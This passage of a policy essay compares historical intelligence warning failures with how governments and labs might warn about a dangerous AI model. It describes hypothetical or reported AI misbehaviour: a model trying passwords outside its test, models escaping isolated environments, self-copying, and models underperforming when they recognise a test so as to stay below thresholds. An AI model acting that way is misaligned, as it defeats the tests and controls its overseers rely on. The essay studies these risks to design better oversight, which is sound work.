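Suppose the letter about the invented Model K reaches the National Cyber Director on 9 March. The director confirms receipt, asks for more evidence, and is still waiting for it on 20 March, when hospitals no longer have time to fix their weaknesses before the release. The outcome is the same whether a warning unit or an ordinary tester wrote the letter. A third group of writers therefore thinks that who issues a warning matters less than what happens next. They would settle who must act on a warning, and how, before deciding how to organise the analysts.

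### Betts on why reorganising disappoints

The classic version of this argument is Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). Betts, a political scientist who had worked briefly for the National Security Council, concluded that major intelligence failures came mainly from leaders' psychology rather than from analysts overlooking data. Leaders often heard a correct estimate and dismissed it, so he thought that reorganising the analysts could not prevent such failures.

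Trujillo (2012), in *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?*, sets out the three causes of intelligence failure that Betts identified. One is perspective, because people remember the disasters and never count the days when intelligence worked. A good record can also mislead. Betts repeats a story about a Foreign Office researcher who denied every prediction of war from 1903 to 1950 and was "only wrong twice". The most common cause is poor communication between analysts and leaders, which reformers usually try to fix because it is the easiest to see. Betts thought the most important cause was perception, meaning that analysts and leaders fit new evidence to what they already believe, which reorganisation does not change.

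Betts also argued that each standard remedy creates its own problem. If analysts always assume the worst, every threat looks the same and leaders stop reacting. If several agencies argue their cases before a leader, the leader can pick whichever view suits existing policy. An official devil's advocate can make a weak argument look respectable, or colleagues can ignore a strong one because disagreeing is the advocate's job. Leaders could likewise discount a warning unit because its job is to warn. Attaching the trackers' objections to its warnings would help a careful reader, but would also give a reluctant director an excuse to do nothing.

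Two crises in the 1970s show how fixing one failure can cause another. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, analysts disregarded signs of an attack because finished assessments had played down the risk. A rule to trust raw reports would have helped then, but it would have done harm in the Cyprus crisis a year later, when American officials paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to careful analysis.

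Betts also listed the reforms proposed for Israeli intelligence after the 1973 war, including a special adviser to the prime minister and a central evaluation unit. The United States already had a counterpart to each, and American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war.

This is good evidence against expecting much from a new structure, but it doesn't show that structure is irrelevant. By Trujillo's account, Betts accepted that small reforms might make errors less likely. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007), Betts argued in a later book that improving one function of intelligence damages others, so reformers should make incremental changes. Brookings' *The CIA and the Cult of Reorganization* adds that a reorganisation is sure to have drawbacks but may not bring benefits. These arguments count heavily against a large new warning agency, but much less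 against giving one tester an extra duty.

It is also hard to separate a leader's mistake from mistakes in the warning itself. A leader who ignores one of the over-hedged warnings that Grabo complained about has made a poor decision, but the analysts and editors who hedged it contributed to that decision.

### Waiting for certainty

Leaders who take a warning seriously may still wait for better evidence. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes a meeting at which American officers tried to define "unambiguous warning" for a military plan. Everyone agreed that the plan needed the term, but after more than 90 minutes they disagreed more about its definition than when they started.

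It is a fallacy to believe that intelligence will supply an unmistakable sign of war in time for final preparations. Copple wants military planners to assume they will get only ambiguous warning, and to base their plans on what an enemy is ready to do. The same warning can convince one government and not another. American and British intelligence warned of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine three months ahead, but Germany and France did not believe Putin was serious, so the invasion caught them off guard.

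For Model K, unmistakable evidence would be a criminal using the model against a hospital. That cannot happen until the lab releases the model on 30 March, but hospitals have to start work by 16 March. A director who insists on that evidence has in effect decided to leave them exposed. A director following Copple's advice would decide in advance which steps to take on weak evidence. Telling hospitals to fix known weaknesses is worthwhile even if no attack comes. Holding back the lab's product costs more, so it could reasonably require stronger evidence.

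### Finders, coordinators and defenders

Two American proposals try to connect evidence about AI to people who will act on it. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, adapted a practice from cybersecurity, in which someone who finds a software flaw privately tells the people who can fix it before the public hears. All three worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and the Federation of American Scientists published their memo. Their system has three roles:

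1. A *finder* discovers that a model has a dangerous capability and reports it. Finders include lab staff, government testers, contractors and independent researchers.
2. A *coordinator*, which is a single government office, judges how serious the report is and sends it to the right working group.
3. *Defenders* check the threat and respond while the finding is still private. The lab might restrict access to the model, for example, while agencies use its abilities to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

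Under this system, the people who tested Model K would send their log to the coordinator, and the working group on cyberattacks would handle the next steps. The testers would not need to know which official can reach hospitals. Reports would also arrive before any harm occurred, unlike the incident reports that state laws require.

The memo proposed placing the coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The coordinator would have 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the president and the National Security Council.

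A longer version, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), identifies four gaps in the existing arrangements. Tests were unreliable, finders had reasons not to report, and the government made little use of the reports it got. The fourth was a "defense gap": no agency was clearly responsible for particular risks, especially newer ones such as models that act autonomously or deceive people. A coordinator can do little with a report if no agency is required to receive it.

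The proposal specifies who should respond but gives less detail on what they should do, leaving that to plans the working groups would write. It also relied on an executive order by President Biden that required labs to report test results. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn the order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The vulnerability clearinghouse of June 2026 follows a similar pattern for software flaws.

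### Mehta's rules borrowed from banking

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adds actions agreed in advance to the three roles. Mehta bases the scheme on bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators now check whether each bank can survive its own losses and whether many banks are building up the same risk at once. Mehta thinks AI oversight mostly does the first kind of check. The scheme covers models that labs use internally, which are often the most capable and the least regulated.

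In the first layer, a finder can report a dangerous capability, a sign that a model is escaping control, a security breach, or an alignment failure such as a hidden backdoor. Every report follows the same schema, which covers where the lab is using the model, the evidence (such as transcripts), the state of the lab's security, and three risk scores. The coordinator sends each report to one of four working groups, each with a playbook of agreed actions such as cutting the model off from the network or revoking its access. The coordinator can also see patterns that no single lab can, such as the same trick for bypassing safeguards working on two labs' models within the same period.

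The second layer uses the three scores to decide how tightly a lab must restrict a model. The first estimates how much damage the model could do if it went wrong:

> effective compute-at-risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

Here *C* is the computing power used in training. *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach into other systems, both on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is the highest in the industry. The second score counts hours of expert testing:

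> weighted hours = sum of (hours × independence of the tester × access to the model)

The third, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Under Mehta's scheme, a lab that discloses less faces tighter rules. In Mehta's example, a hypothetical research agent is trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The best guesses for *A* and *R* are 0.70 and 0.15, which give a score of 3.15 × 10^25. But the lab has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the coordinator uses the top of each range, 0.85 and 0.25. That doubles the score to 6.4 × 10^25 and puts the agent in the strictest tier, which begins at 5 × 10^25.

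The agent also fails on testing. Its testers spent 1,680 hours on it, but only 588 count towards the required 1,000, because the lab's own team did most of the work and its hours carry a weight of 0.3. On consistency it scores 0.62 where the tier requires 0.75. The lab must therefore restrict the agent's network access, stop it writing to the company's production code until an independent audit, add no users or tools, and arrange more outside testing. (All the thresholds are illustrative.)

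Setting the rule in advance answers Betts better than adding another office would. Officials choose the rule before they know which lab it will inconvenience, so they have less chance to explain away unwelcome evidence later.

The formula works poorly for a model in an isolated test environment, which has almost no reach and so scores close to zero. The OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face in 2026 started in such an environment, as the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) notes. Mehta would set a small minimum for *R* to prevent near-zero scores. But with the example's computing power and the higher autonomy figure, a model would need an *R* of about 0.2 to reach the strictest tier, which is more than the best guess for an agent with 400 users. Mehta also includes a second trigger, which tightens controls at once when a model crosses a declared threshold on a test of dangerous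 capabilities. This would catch a model skilled at hacking, because labs already test for that.

Mehta lists seven ways the scheme could fail:

| Failure | How it could happen | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | Labs lobby officials and later hire them | Waiting periods before officials join labs |
| Abuse by the state | The government uses safety reports to spy on labs or coerce them | Legal limits on the data; powers that expire |
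| Protection for big labs | Only they can afford to comply | Lighter duties for small developers |
| Gaps between countries | Labs move work to places with weaker rules | Shared minimum standards |
| Slowed or hidden research | Strict rules drive work underground | Rules for frontier projects only |
| Racing | Labs rush past a milestone before controls tighten, or conceal progress | Gradual changes based on recent trends |
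| Gaming the scores | Labs choose favourable values for *A* and *R* | Standard scoring tables and outside audits |

Mehta considers gaming the most important of these, since banks gamed their own risk figures. The comparison with banking is also imperfect. A model's capability has no equivalent of a balance sheet that an auditor can check, and nobody has a tool comparable to a central bank's emergency loans once a dangerous model has spread. Mehta concedes that ratios and tiers might create false assurance, and proposes testing the scheme in exercises that measure how long people take to sort and act on reports. The scheme has not yet been tested, and neither of the American agencies that would run it has the legal power to demand reports.

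### What officials did in exercises

Exercises offer some evidence of what happens without such rules. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes one that the Institute for Security and Technology held in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played American agencies and foreign governments. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a lab, then signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough to artificial general intelligence. They had to decide what was true and how to respond while the situation kept changing. Peter Huang, a participant, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it.

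IST ran a second exercise on loss of control that June. Members of its working group had suspected that policymakers knew little about the subject, and IST concluded from the two exercises that they were right. It also concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. The finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. IST's account of the April exercise gives no measurements, such as how long teams took to agree on an action, and no team had a plan, so teams with and without one could not be compared.

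The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* describes another exercise, held in the Rockies in July, where lab leaders met former senior officials. The industry participants expected the government to act decisively with powerful AI tools. The former officials replied that industry had the expertise and that they didn't trust the tools.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, because they ran the same scenario in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing cyberattacks by criminals who used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model. The officials had no agreed point at which an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They did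 not know how exposed their infrastructure was and had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. They found specific advice for the organisations most at risk more useful than broad warnings.

In the second half, a rival model with the same abilities and few safeguards became available for anyone to download. The officials lost the leverage they had over FlowGPT's developer. A plan that relied on asking the developer to restrict FlowGPT would have been useless by then.

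After the exercises, participants wanted thresholds agreed in advance, but the exercises did not test whether thresholds would have helped. Thresholds would presumably save time, but they would not give officials new powers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 111 national security experts surveyed by IST named legal frameworks, along with speed, as the biggest obstacles to confronting AI threats.

### Plans with fixed stages

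China has gone furthest in fitting AI into a national emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, containing the damage and rescuing people, and rebuilding. Officials have used these phases for natural disasters, major accidents and epidemics. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply them to generative AI and sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity.

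Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, suggest measures for each phase. Before an emergency, labs would set capability thresholds and decide what safeguards each one requires. They would then test their models regularly, and computing providers would watch for models copying themselves. During an emergency, labs would suspend access to the model. Afterwards, they would investigate without assigning blame, revise the plan and rehearse it.

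Plans with fixed stages differ most in what has to happen when a stage begins:

| Plan | Stages | What starts a stage | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's guidelines for generative AI | Four phases and four levels of severity | Signs of an incident, then its severity | Recommended steps for AI providers |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework | A yellow line and a red line | Tests of dangerous capabilities | More safeguards at yellow; possible limits on development or release at red |
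| Labs' own safety policies | Capability thresholds | The lab's tests | Safeguards chosen by the lab |
| Mehta's scheme | Tiers of risk | Three scores, or a dangerous test result | Specified restrictions |
| IST's scale | Levels 0 to 5 | Analysts' reading of incidents | No required action |

An advantage of China's approach is that officials already know the phases from other emergencies. But the guidelines are not binding, and Zhang and colleagues find that mechanisms for preparing for AI emergencies are still underdeveloped. They also report a fast response in early 2026, when regulators restricted the AI agent OpenClaw at state-owned companies and government agencies over data security. The government's authority over those users probably helped more than the phases did.

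Companies can also drop a voluntary plan when it becomes hard to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. Eight of 20 companies that promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks had not done so. Betts thought that reforms in general wear away unless the people who use them see a practical benefit. Putting the commitments into law, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, would make them harder to abandon, though the revocation of Biden's order shows that an executive order is not enough.

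### Dangers that no trigger covers

A trigger responds only to what its designers thought of measuring, so relying on one is risky, as Israel found in 1973. Copple describes an informal checklist, known as "the Concept", that Israeli intelligence used to judge whether Egypt was ready for war. According to the Concept, Egypt would not attack without long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from retaliating deep inside Egypt. The head of military intelligence therefore watched Egyptian airfields. But Egypt had decided that its air force would lose too many planes, so it sent its army across the Suez Canal instead.

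Israel planned to call up its reserves at least two days before a war, yet it began a partial call-up on the morning the war started. The plan was sound, but the people who could have triggered it were watching for a different attack, and they were reassured because signs on their checklist were missing.

An AI trigger could fail in the same way. Suppose a lab agrees to isolate any model that takes over the test network in five runs out of ten. Model K does so in four, so the lab takes no action. The January note about an earlier version trying passwords outside the exercise doesn't count towards the trigger. Models may also stay below a threshold by underperforming when they recognise a test, which Mehta acknowledges. Mehta would review the reporting schema every year, and sooner if a new kind of risk emerged, but somebody still has to notice the new risk. China's fourth phase also lets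 officials add a danger they had not foreseen, but only after an emergency has revealed it.

So a trigger cannot replace a person whose job is to notice unforeseen dangers. But the response can be more general than the trigger, because cutting a model's network access, revoking its passwords and preserving its logs would be sensible first steps against many dangers, including some that nobody has identified. Huang doubted that anyone could plan for every threat, but planning the first day of a response is much easier.

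A lab could let one named person, such as a tester or a member of a warning unit, order those steps on judgement alone. That person would give a written reason, and the steps would lapse after 24 hours unless a second person agreed to extend them. Whoever reread the January note would then need to argue only that the passwords were worth a day's investigation, without having to convince a director that a catastrophe was coming.

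## What past warning failures show about separation

Advocates of all three positions cite the same few disasters. A warning system can fail because the people who could have acted heard nothing in time, disbelieved what they heard, or did nothing about it, and each failure needs a different remedy. To help tell these failures apart, a reviewer can ask what the trackers reported, what the estimate was, whether anyone warned, and what the recipient did.

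### Cuba, 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. President Kennedy learned of them on 16 October. *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), written four weeks later, reconstructs what the agency had told Kennedy before that date. The memo is the CIA's account of its own conduct, and in his covering note Lehman mentions an attempt to "write around the President's role".

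The tracking was good. The President's Intelligence Checklist, a forerunner of today's daily brief, reported on 4 August that eleven Soviet ships were heading for Havana, probably with arms. Five days later it reported 32. On 31 August it said photographs from a U-2 spy plane showed at least seven anti-aircraft missile sites. On 21 September it reported that Moscow was looking for volunteers to serve in Cuba, and its writers admitted they had never seen anything like it.

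The estimate of 19 September was wrong. The agencies agreed unanimously that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government and that putting nuclear forces in Cuba would be "incompatible with Soviet policy as we presently estimate it", though they said the possibility needed careful examination. Lehman thought they had misjudged how much risk the Soviets would accept and had paid too little attention to the pace of the shipments. Only weeks earlier, the Soviets had taken a similar but smaller risk when their crews took submarines on war patrols for Indonesia. But the estimators had no direct evidence of the missiles, and Lehman judged that a spy plane could not have photographed missile equipment at the first site, San Cristobal, before 17 September.

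John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, did warn that there might be missiles in Cuba. He raised the possibility with other officials on 10 August, and the president discussed it with his advisers on 23 August. In September McCone sent five cables from his honeymoon on the French Riviera. He asked why the Soviets would build such expensive air defences in Cuba unless they had something to hide from spy planes, a suspicion he called a hunch.

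Kennedy responded to the August warning by ordering more analysis and reconnaissance. But at a White House meeting on 10 September, the Secretary of State objected to long flights over Cuba because one U-2 had just strayed over Soviet territory and another had been lost over China. The group agreed on four short flights that avoided the known anti-aircraft sites, which were there to protect the planned missile sites. Bad weather then spread these flights over 26 days. When McCone returned, he demanded full coverage, but according to *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux* (2013) he got only a curtailed flight over western Cuba.

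The CIA's analysts had meanwhile come to suspect from informants' reports that there were missiles in Cuba. One informant had seen a convoy in Havana on 12 September carrying long objects under canvas, and another had seen a convoy near San Cristobal five days later. By 3 October the analysts had connected the two reports and asked for photographs. They could not publish their suspicion, because the heads of the agencies had banned items on offensive weapons in case they leaked. The subject was highly sensitive. The Hoover Institution notes that Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviets on 4 and 13 September against placing such weapons in Cuba. The analysts did not know that the president had been discussing missiles since August, or that the planned flights would miss the area they had asked about. A U-2 photographed that area on 14 October. Lehman thought that without the ban, the president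 might have heard about the suspicious activity just over a week sooner.

Lehman observed that daily reporting ran independently of the estimates, which made it a check on them. That is a good reason to let trackers and estimators reach their own conclusions. But officials had also restricted what each group could know, and this caused delays. The case also supports a lower standard of evidence for warnings, since McCone's argument was sound but he could not have proved it by mid-September.

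The Cuban missile crisis gives less support to the idea of a separate staff, because the United States already had one. The Watch Committee had a permanent staff of 25, according to *Monitoring of War Indicators*. On 25 October, nine days after Kennedy learned of the missiles, McCone passed on the committee's report about Soviet readiness, according to a record from the National Security Archive (2022). McCone's was the only dissent Lehman could find on record for the first half of September.

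### Israel, 1973 and 2023

While Israeli intelligence was watching Egypt's airfields in 1973, Egypt disguised its war preparations as a military exercise, as Copple describes. From the late 1960s, its army had simulated an invasion near the Suez Canal every year, until Israeli analysts expected a surge of troops each autumn. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilising reservists for the exercise. On 4 October it dismissed some of them, after giving public notice that it had released 20,000. Israel's head of military intelligence thought the Egyptian air force could not act before the winter at the earliest. Israel's commanders realised only on 5 October that this was not another exercise.

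Copple blames the collection and interpretation of intelligence. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, an article on how to judge warnings, adds that Israeli leaders did receive a warning but hesitated because calling up the reserves would have hurt the economy and might have prompted Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. The two accounts fit together, because a leader who hears from intelligence that war is unlikely has less reason to accept those consequences.

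The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, recommended reforms to bring more diverse and dissenting views into intelligence analysis. Military intelligence set up a small department to argue against the prevailing view. The department still existed when Hamas attacked from Gaza in October 2023. Israel had obtained Hamas's plan long before, but Copple reports that officials in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, dismissed it as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative". They thought that Hamas couldn't carry out the attack and that fear of Israel's response would deter Hamas from trying.

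The failure of 1973 supports the advocates of a separate warning mindset, since Israel needed someone to ask what else Egypt might do. But their remedy can fail, as it did in 2023, because a country can create an office for dissent and still hold on to a mistaken assumption. One failure doesn't prove that the office was useless, since it may have corrected other mistakes in those fifty years that outsiders never heard about.

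### The summer of 2001

In the months before 11 September 2001, American agencies picked up so many signs of a coming al-Qaeda attack that the official 9/11 Commission titled a chapter of its report "The System Was Blinking Red". The agencies had no recent joint judgement of what the signs meant, because their last national estimate on terrorism dated from 1997.

On 6 August 2001, the President's Daily Brief told George W. Bush that Osama bin Laden was determined to attack inside the United States. In his May 2026 testimony to Congress, *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*, Hoffman called this the thirty-sixth such warning and questioned whether 9/11 was fundamentally an intelligence failure. But the 9/11 Commission's count of 36 covered every item so far that year relating to bin Laden or al-Qaeda, and this was the first devoted to an attack on American soil. Putting it in the daily brief may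 have hidden that difference, since a president who had read 35 items on the subject could easily take it for one more. The item also gave no date for an attack and contained no request for a decision.

The brief of 6 August left out two leads that might have stopped the attack. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* (2026) recalls that American agents had tracked two of the future hijackers and then lost them. The Commission found four occasions in 2001 when the CIA, the FBI or both could have resumed the search. An FBI agent in Arizona had also written to headquarters that al-Qaeda members were training at flight schools there. Ikani cites research that the administration had made missile defence the centrepiece of its security policy and was not receptive to warnings about terrorists.

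The Commission wanted the agencies to work together, so Congress wrote a National Counterterrorism Center into law in 2004 to combine foreign and domestic reports on terrorism. Putting the reports in one place did not ensure that anyone would read them together. On Christmas Day 2009, a passenger tried to set off a device on a flight to Detroit, but it failed to detonate. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) recounts that the new centre and the CIA already had information about him, but the staff responsible for watchlists had not searched all the available databases.

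The events of 2001 therefore support a separate warning product, from which Bush would have learned how this item differed from the others and what he could order. They also support clearer responsibility for following up a lead. They provide little support for a separate staff, because there was a National Intelligence Officer for Warning throughout.

### Iraq's missing weapons

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged in their October 2002 national estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In 2005, a presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction reported that the daily briefs to senior officials had been even more misleading than the estimate and, if anything, more alarmist and less nuanced.

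The commission blamed the format of the daily brief. Each item has an eye-catching headline and little room for doubts, and a run of similar items can make a few sources look like many. Suppose one defector describes a weapons laboratory, and the brief mentions his story in ten items over six months. Every item may accurately report what he said, but a busy reader will remember ten confirmations. The estimate at least included dissents, such as the State Department's doubts about the nuclear programme.

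This is the best case for keeping tracking and estimating apart, because the trackers were in effect giving readers an estimate piece by piece without weighing it as a whole. It also counts against Gentry and Gordon's proposal to let a warning unit skip coordination altogether. The estimate was still wrong after coordination, but coordination showed readers the objections, and attaching objections to a warning would do the same.

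### Yugoslavia and Ukraine

In October 1990 American intelligence warned in an estimate that Yugoslavia would cease to function as a federal state within a year and would probably break up within two. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence eight months later. Manosevitz notes that Gentry and Gordon use the case to show how senior officials can ignore an excellent analysis because they don't like the message.

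"Accurate but ignored" is a slightly generous description of the estimate. It predicted bitter violence but described a full-scale war between the republics as unlikely. It also said that the United States and its allies could do little to hold the country together, which gave officials some excuse for doing nothing. Unlike the invented letter about Model K, it included no action or deadline. Somebody could have written a separate warning that assumed the country would break up and focused on what might still limit the killing. The main failure was in the response, but a better warning might have improved that response.

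The American and British warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 were much closer to the ideal. The trackers reported Russian troops moving to the border and, on 19 February, field hospitals being set up nearby. The analysts said months ahead that Russia could invade, and the two governments published much of what they knew. Ikani counts this as a full success for American intelligence because the Biden administration understood and accepted the warning, even though the warning did not stop the war.

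Other recipients were harder to convince. Ukraine's president played down the danger in public. Germany doubted the warning so deeply that the head of its foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. Ikani attributes much of the German and French disbelief in 2022 to the false alarm over Iraq in 2003, and some to America's surprise at the fall of Kabul a few months before the invasion. A French insider said that American intelligence "was considered to be prone to political manipulation".

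Analysts in the ordinary agencies produced this success more than ten years after intelligence leaders abolished the warning officer's post. This is good evidence that a country can warn well without a separate warning office, at least when the danger is visible from space and takes months to build up.

### Grading the cases

Ikani thinks that calling a warning either a success or a failure hides what went wrong, and proposes grading it on three dimensions. The analytical dimension covers whether analysts understood the threat correctly and in time. The process dimension covers whether the warning reached the right people, and the political dimension covers whether those people took it seriously and considered acting. Each dimension has five grades, from full success to complete failure.

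One of Ikani's examples shows why the dimensions need separate grades. In 2015 American intelligence knew that Russian hackers were inside the Democratic National Committee's computers, so the analysis gets full marks. But the FBI agent who phoned the committee reached only the help desk. An employee who later took his call doubted that he was from the FBI and wrote only a mild memo. The committee did not fully cooperate for another nine months, so Ikani grades the process a significant failure. A safety institute that had to phone a hospital about Model K could have the same trouble unless the two had agreed on a contact beforehand.

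Before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden repeatedly warned their EU colleagues at the right meetings. Ikani rates the warning process a near success but the response a significant failure, because other governments dismissed the ministers as "Russia hawks". Betts feared that an official devil's advocate would be dismissed in much the same way.

Ikani's definitions give roughly these grades for the six cases. (Only the American grades for Ukraine are Ikani's own.)

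| Case | Analysis | Process | Response | Where the chain broke | Position it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, September 1962 | Significant failure | Moderate | Moderate | The estimate, then slow reconnaissance | Separate standard of evidence, with shared information |
| Israel, 1973 | Significant failure | Moderate | Significant failure | The estimate | Separate warning staff, but 2023 weakens the case |
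| United States, 2001 | Moderate | Significant failure | Significant failure | Between agencies, then at the top | Repair the response; separate product |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Complete failure (false alarm) | Fast and wide delivery | Accepted | The analysis, which daily briefs amplified | Leave warning to estimators, apart from daily tracking |
| Yugoslavia, 1990 | Near success | Near success | Complete failure | The response | Repair the response; separate product |
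| Ukraine, 2022 | Full success | Full success | Full success in Washington; significant failure in Paris and Berlin | Allies' response | Leave warning to trackers and estimators; repair the response |

Iraq does not fit the scheme well, because Ikani's grades assume that a real threat exists. The briefs reached the right people quickly and were believed, which would normally count as success on two of the three dimensions. Because the analysis was bad, that speed and trust made the outcome worse. Reforms that speed up delivery and make leaders more receptive would therefore probably make false alarms more damaging too.

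The grades also depend on the date chosen as the end of the case. Cuba looks like a failure if the case ends on 19 September, but a success if it ends a month later, when Kennedy learned of the missiles in time to get them removed. According to a History News Network article, scholars have celebrated the discovery since the 1960s and played down the equally striking failure to warn.

### What a list of failures cannot show

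The table cannot show whether separate warning offices work, because it lists mostly failures. The United States had such an office during all four of its failures in the table and none during its one clear success, but that pattern could appear even if the offices helped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments face 100 dangers. Those with a warning office face 80 of them and miss 10%, while those without one face 20 and miss 20%. A list of failures would then include eight from governments with an office and only four from those without, even though governments with an office missed a smaller share of the dangers they faced.

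> missed with a unit: 80 × 10% = 8
>
> missed without a unit: 20 × 20% = 4

A historian who studied only the 12 failures would find a warning unit in two-thirds of them, even though the units had halved the rate of failure. To judge the units fairly, the historian would also need to study the 88 dangers that governments did not miss.

Successful warnings are hard to find. Ikani points out that they attract less study because they are less visible and often stay secret. The House Intelligence Committee says the same of the counterterrorism centre, whose successes probably go unreported while its failures make the news. Some successes can't be confirmed. If no attack follows the warning about Model K, for example, nobody can tell whether the warning prevented one. Still, separate offices have had some success, such as the warning officer's correct judgement before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

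Hindsight also makes the true signals look clearer than they were. The two convoy reports from Cuba seem obvious now, but Lehman found 211 earlier reports of missile activity in the CIA's files from before 1962, and every one was false or mistaken. A simple way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

> chance that the next report is right = (0 + 1) / (211 + 2) ≈ 0.5%

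An analyst with no other information would have been right to doubt the next report. The convoy reports were more credible because one witness's description closely matched a real missile and the second report was consistent with the first.

The inquiries are not neutral either. In a declassified record held by The Black Vault, Kennedy's national security adviser complained that McCone's report on the Cuban case gave policymakers most of the blame. The CIA's *Consultants Report on the Estimative Process* (1963) came from three people who met for four days and acknowledged that they could not investigate thoroughly.

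The House committee recommends that agencies study their correct judgements as carefully as their mistakes. It also suggests asking whether analysts would have judged the same reports differently if they had concerned another country. A safety institute could test this with little effort by giving its testers old logs with the lab's name changed, including logs from models that turned out to be harmless. If the testers issued a warning about one lab but not another on identical evidence, the institute would have found a bias without waiting for a disaster to reveal it.

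### Applying the 9/11 lesson to AI

The House committee published its review on 31 August 2026, shortly before the 25th anniversary of the 9/11 attacks. It applies the lesson of the attacks to AI mainly through the testimony of Ben Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Buchanan argued that before 2001 the government had failed to take seriously a threat that did not fit its categories, and had failed to connect information scattered across institutions. He thought AI posed a similar challenge, made harder because private companies hold the most important evidence.

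The committee's recommendation on AI concerns "black swan" risks, above all that advanced models could help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. The committee asks the agencies to consider how to keep such tools from terrorists and other rogue actors, and to adopt AI faster themselves, including for warning. It does not say which office should warn about a dangerous model or set a threshold for doing so. Gizmodo fairly complained that the specific measures remain a mystery.

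The committee generally favours integration, with more centres where analysts, collectors and operators from different agencies work together on one problem. But for covert pressure by foreign states, it also wants agencies to look for patterns across many small events and to require less proof of a government's intentions. This amounts to a separate standard of evidence without a separate staff, an arrangement the Cuban case also supports.

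The comparison with 9/11 works best for AI misuse. If criminals planned to attack a hospital with Model K, they would have to get access to it, choose a target and perhaps recruit help, and investigators could look for signs of each step. As with 9/11, the evidence would be scattered. The lab would have the test logs, the police would have the criminals' messages, and the hospital would know its own weaknesses.

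It works less well when a model causes harm that nobody intended. Soviet leaders had decided to send the missiles, so there was a secret that a spy or a camera could discover. A model that tries passwords outside its exercise may not be following a plan that existed before the run, and its developers may be as surprised as anyone. There might be no preparations to detect, such as the ships or the field hospitals.

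Testers have no secret to steal, but they can repeat an experiment. Israeli analysts could watch the autumn of 1973 only once, while a lab that still has the January version of Model K can rerun the exercise many times. If the model tries no passwords in *n* runs, the testers can be about 95% confident that the rate at which it does so is below 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 runs. That figure holds only under the test conditions. If the model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently, the clean runs are falsely reassuring, as Egypt's yearly exercises were for Israeli analysts.

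The obstacles to sharing evidence are different too. In 2001 the CIA and the FBI both worked for the president, who could order them to cooperate. A lab is a private company with a product to sell, and a new government centre would see the January log only if the lab volunteered it or the law required it. But the government has more ways to respond, because it has more influence over a lab than it had over al-Qaeda or the Soviet Union. It can ask the lab to delay a release, and the lab can switch the model off, as long as nobody has stolen or published the weights.

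## Whether the language of probability can carry a warning

The estimate for the invented Model K already gives a 5% chance of an attack that shuts down a hospital. If the National Cyber Director would act on that figure alone, the separate letter adds little. But the director would have to understand the probability as the estimators meant it and recognize that even such a low figure warrants action. Researchers know a good deal about how readers understand probabilities, but much less about what readers do in response.

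### Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), describes how the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

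Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant. One had meant a 20% chance, another 80%, and the rest something in between. This troubled him more than the official's mistake. The board had discussed and approved the sentence without noticing that its members disagreed, and it had already issued 28 other estimates in the same way.

Readers can also take a vague phrase to mean the opposite of what its writer intended. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that in 1961 the American military chiefs privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. They told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this expected readers to take it as "not too good". Kennedy took it as encouragement, and the invasion at the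 Bay of Pigs went ahead.

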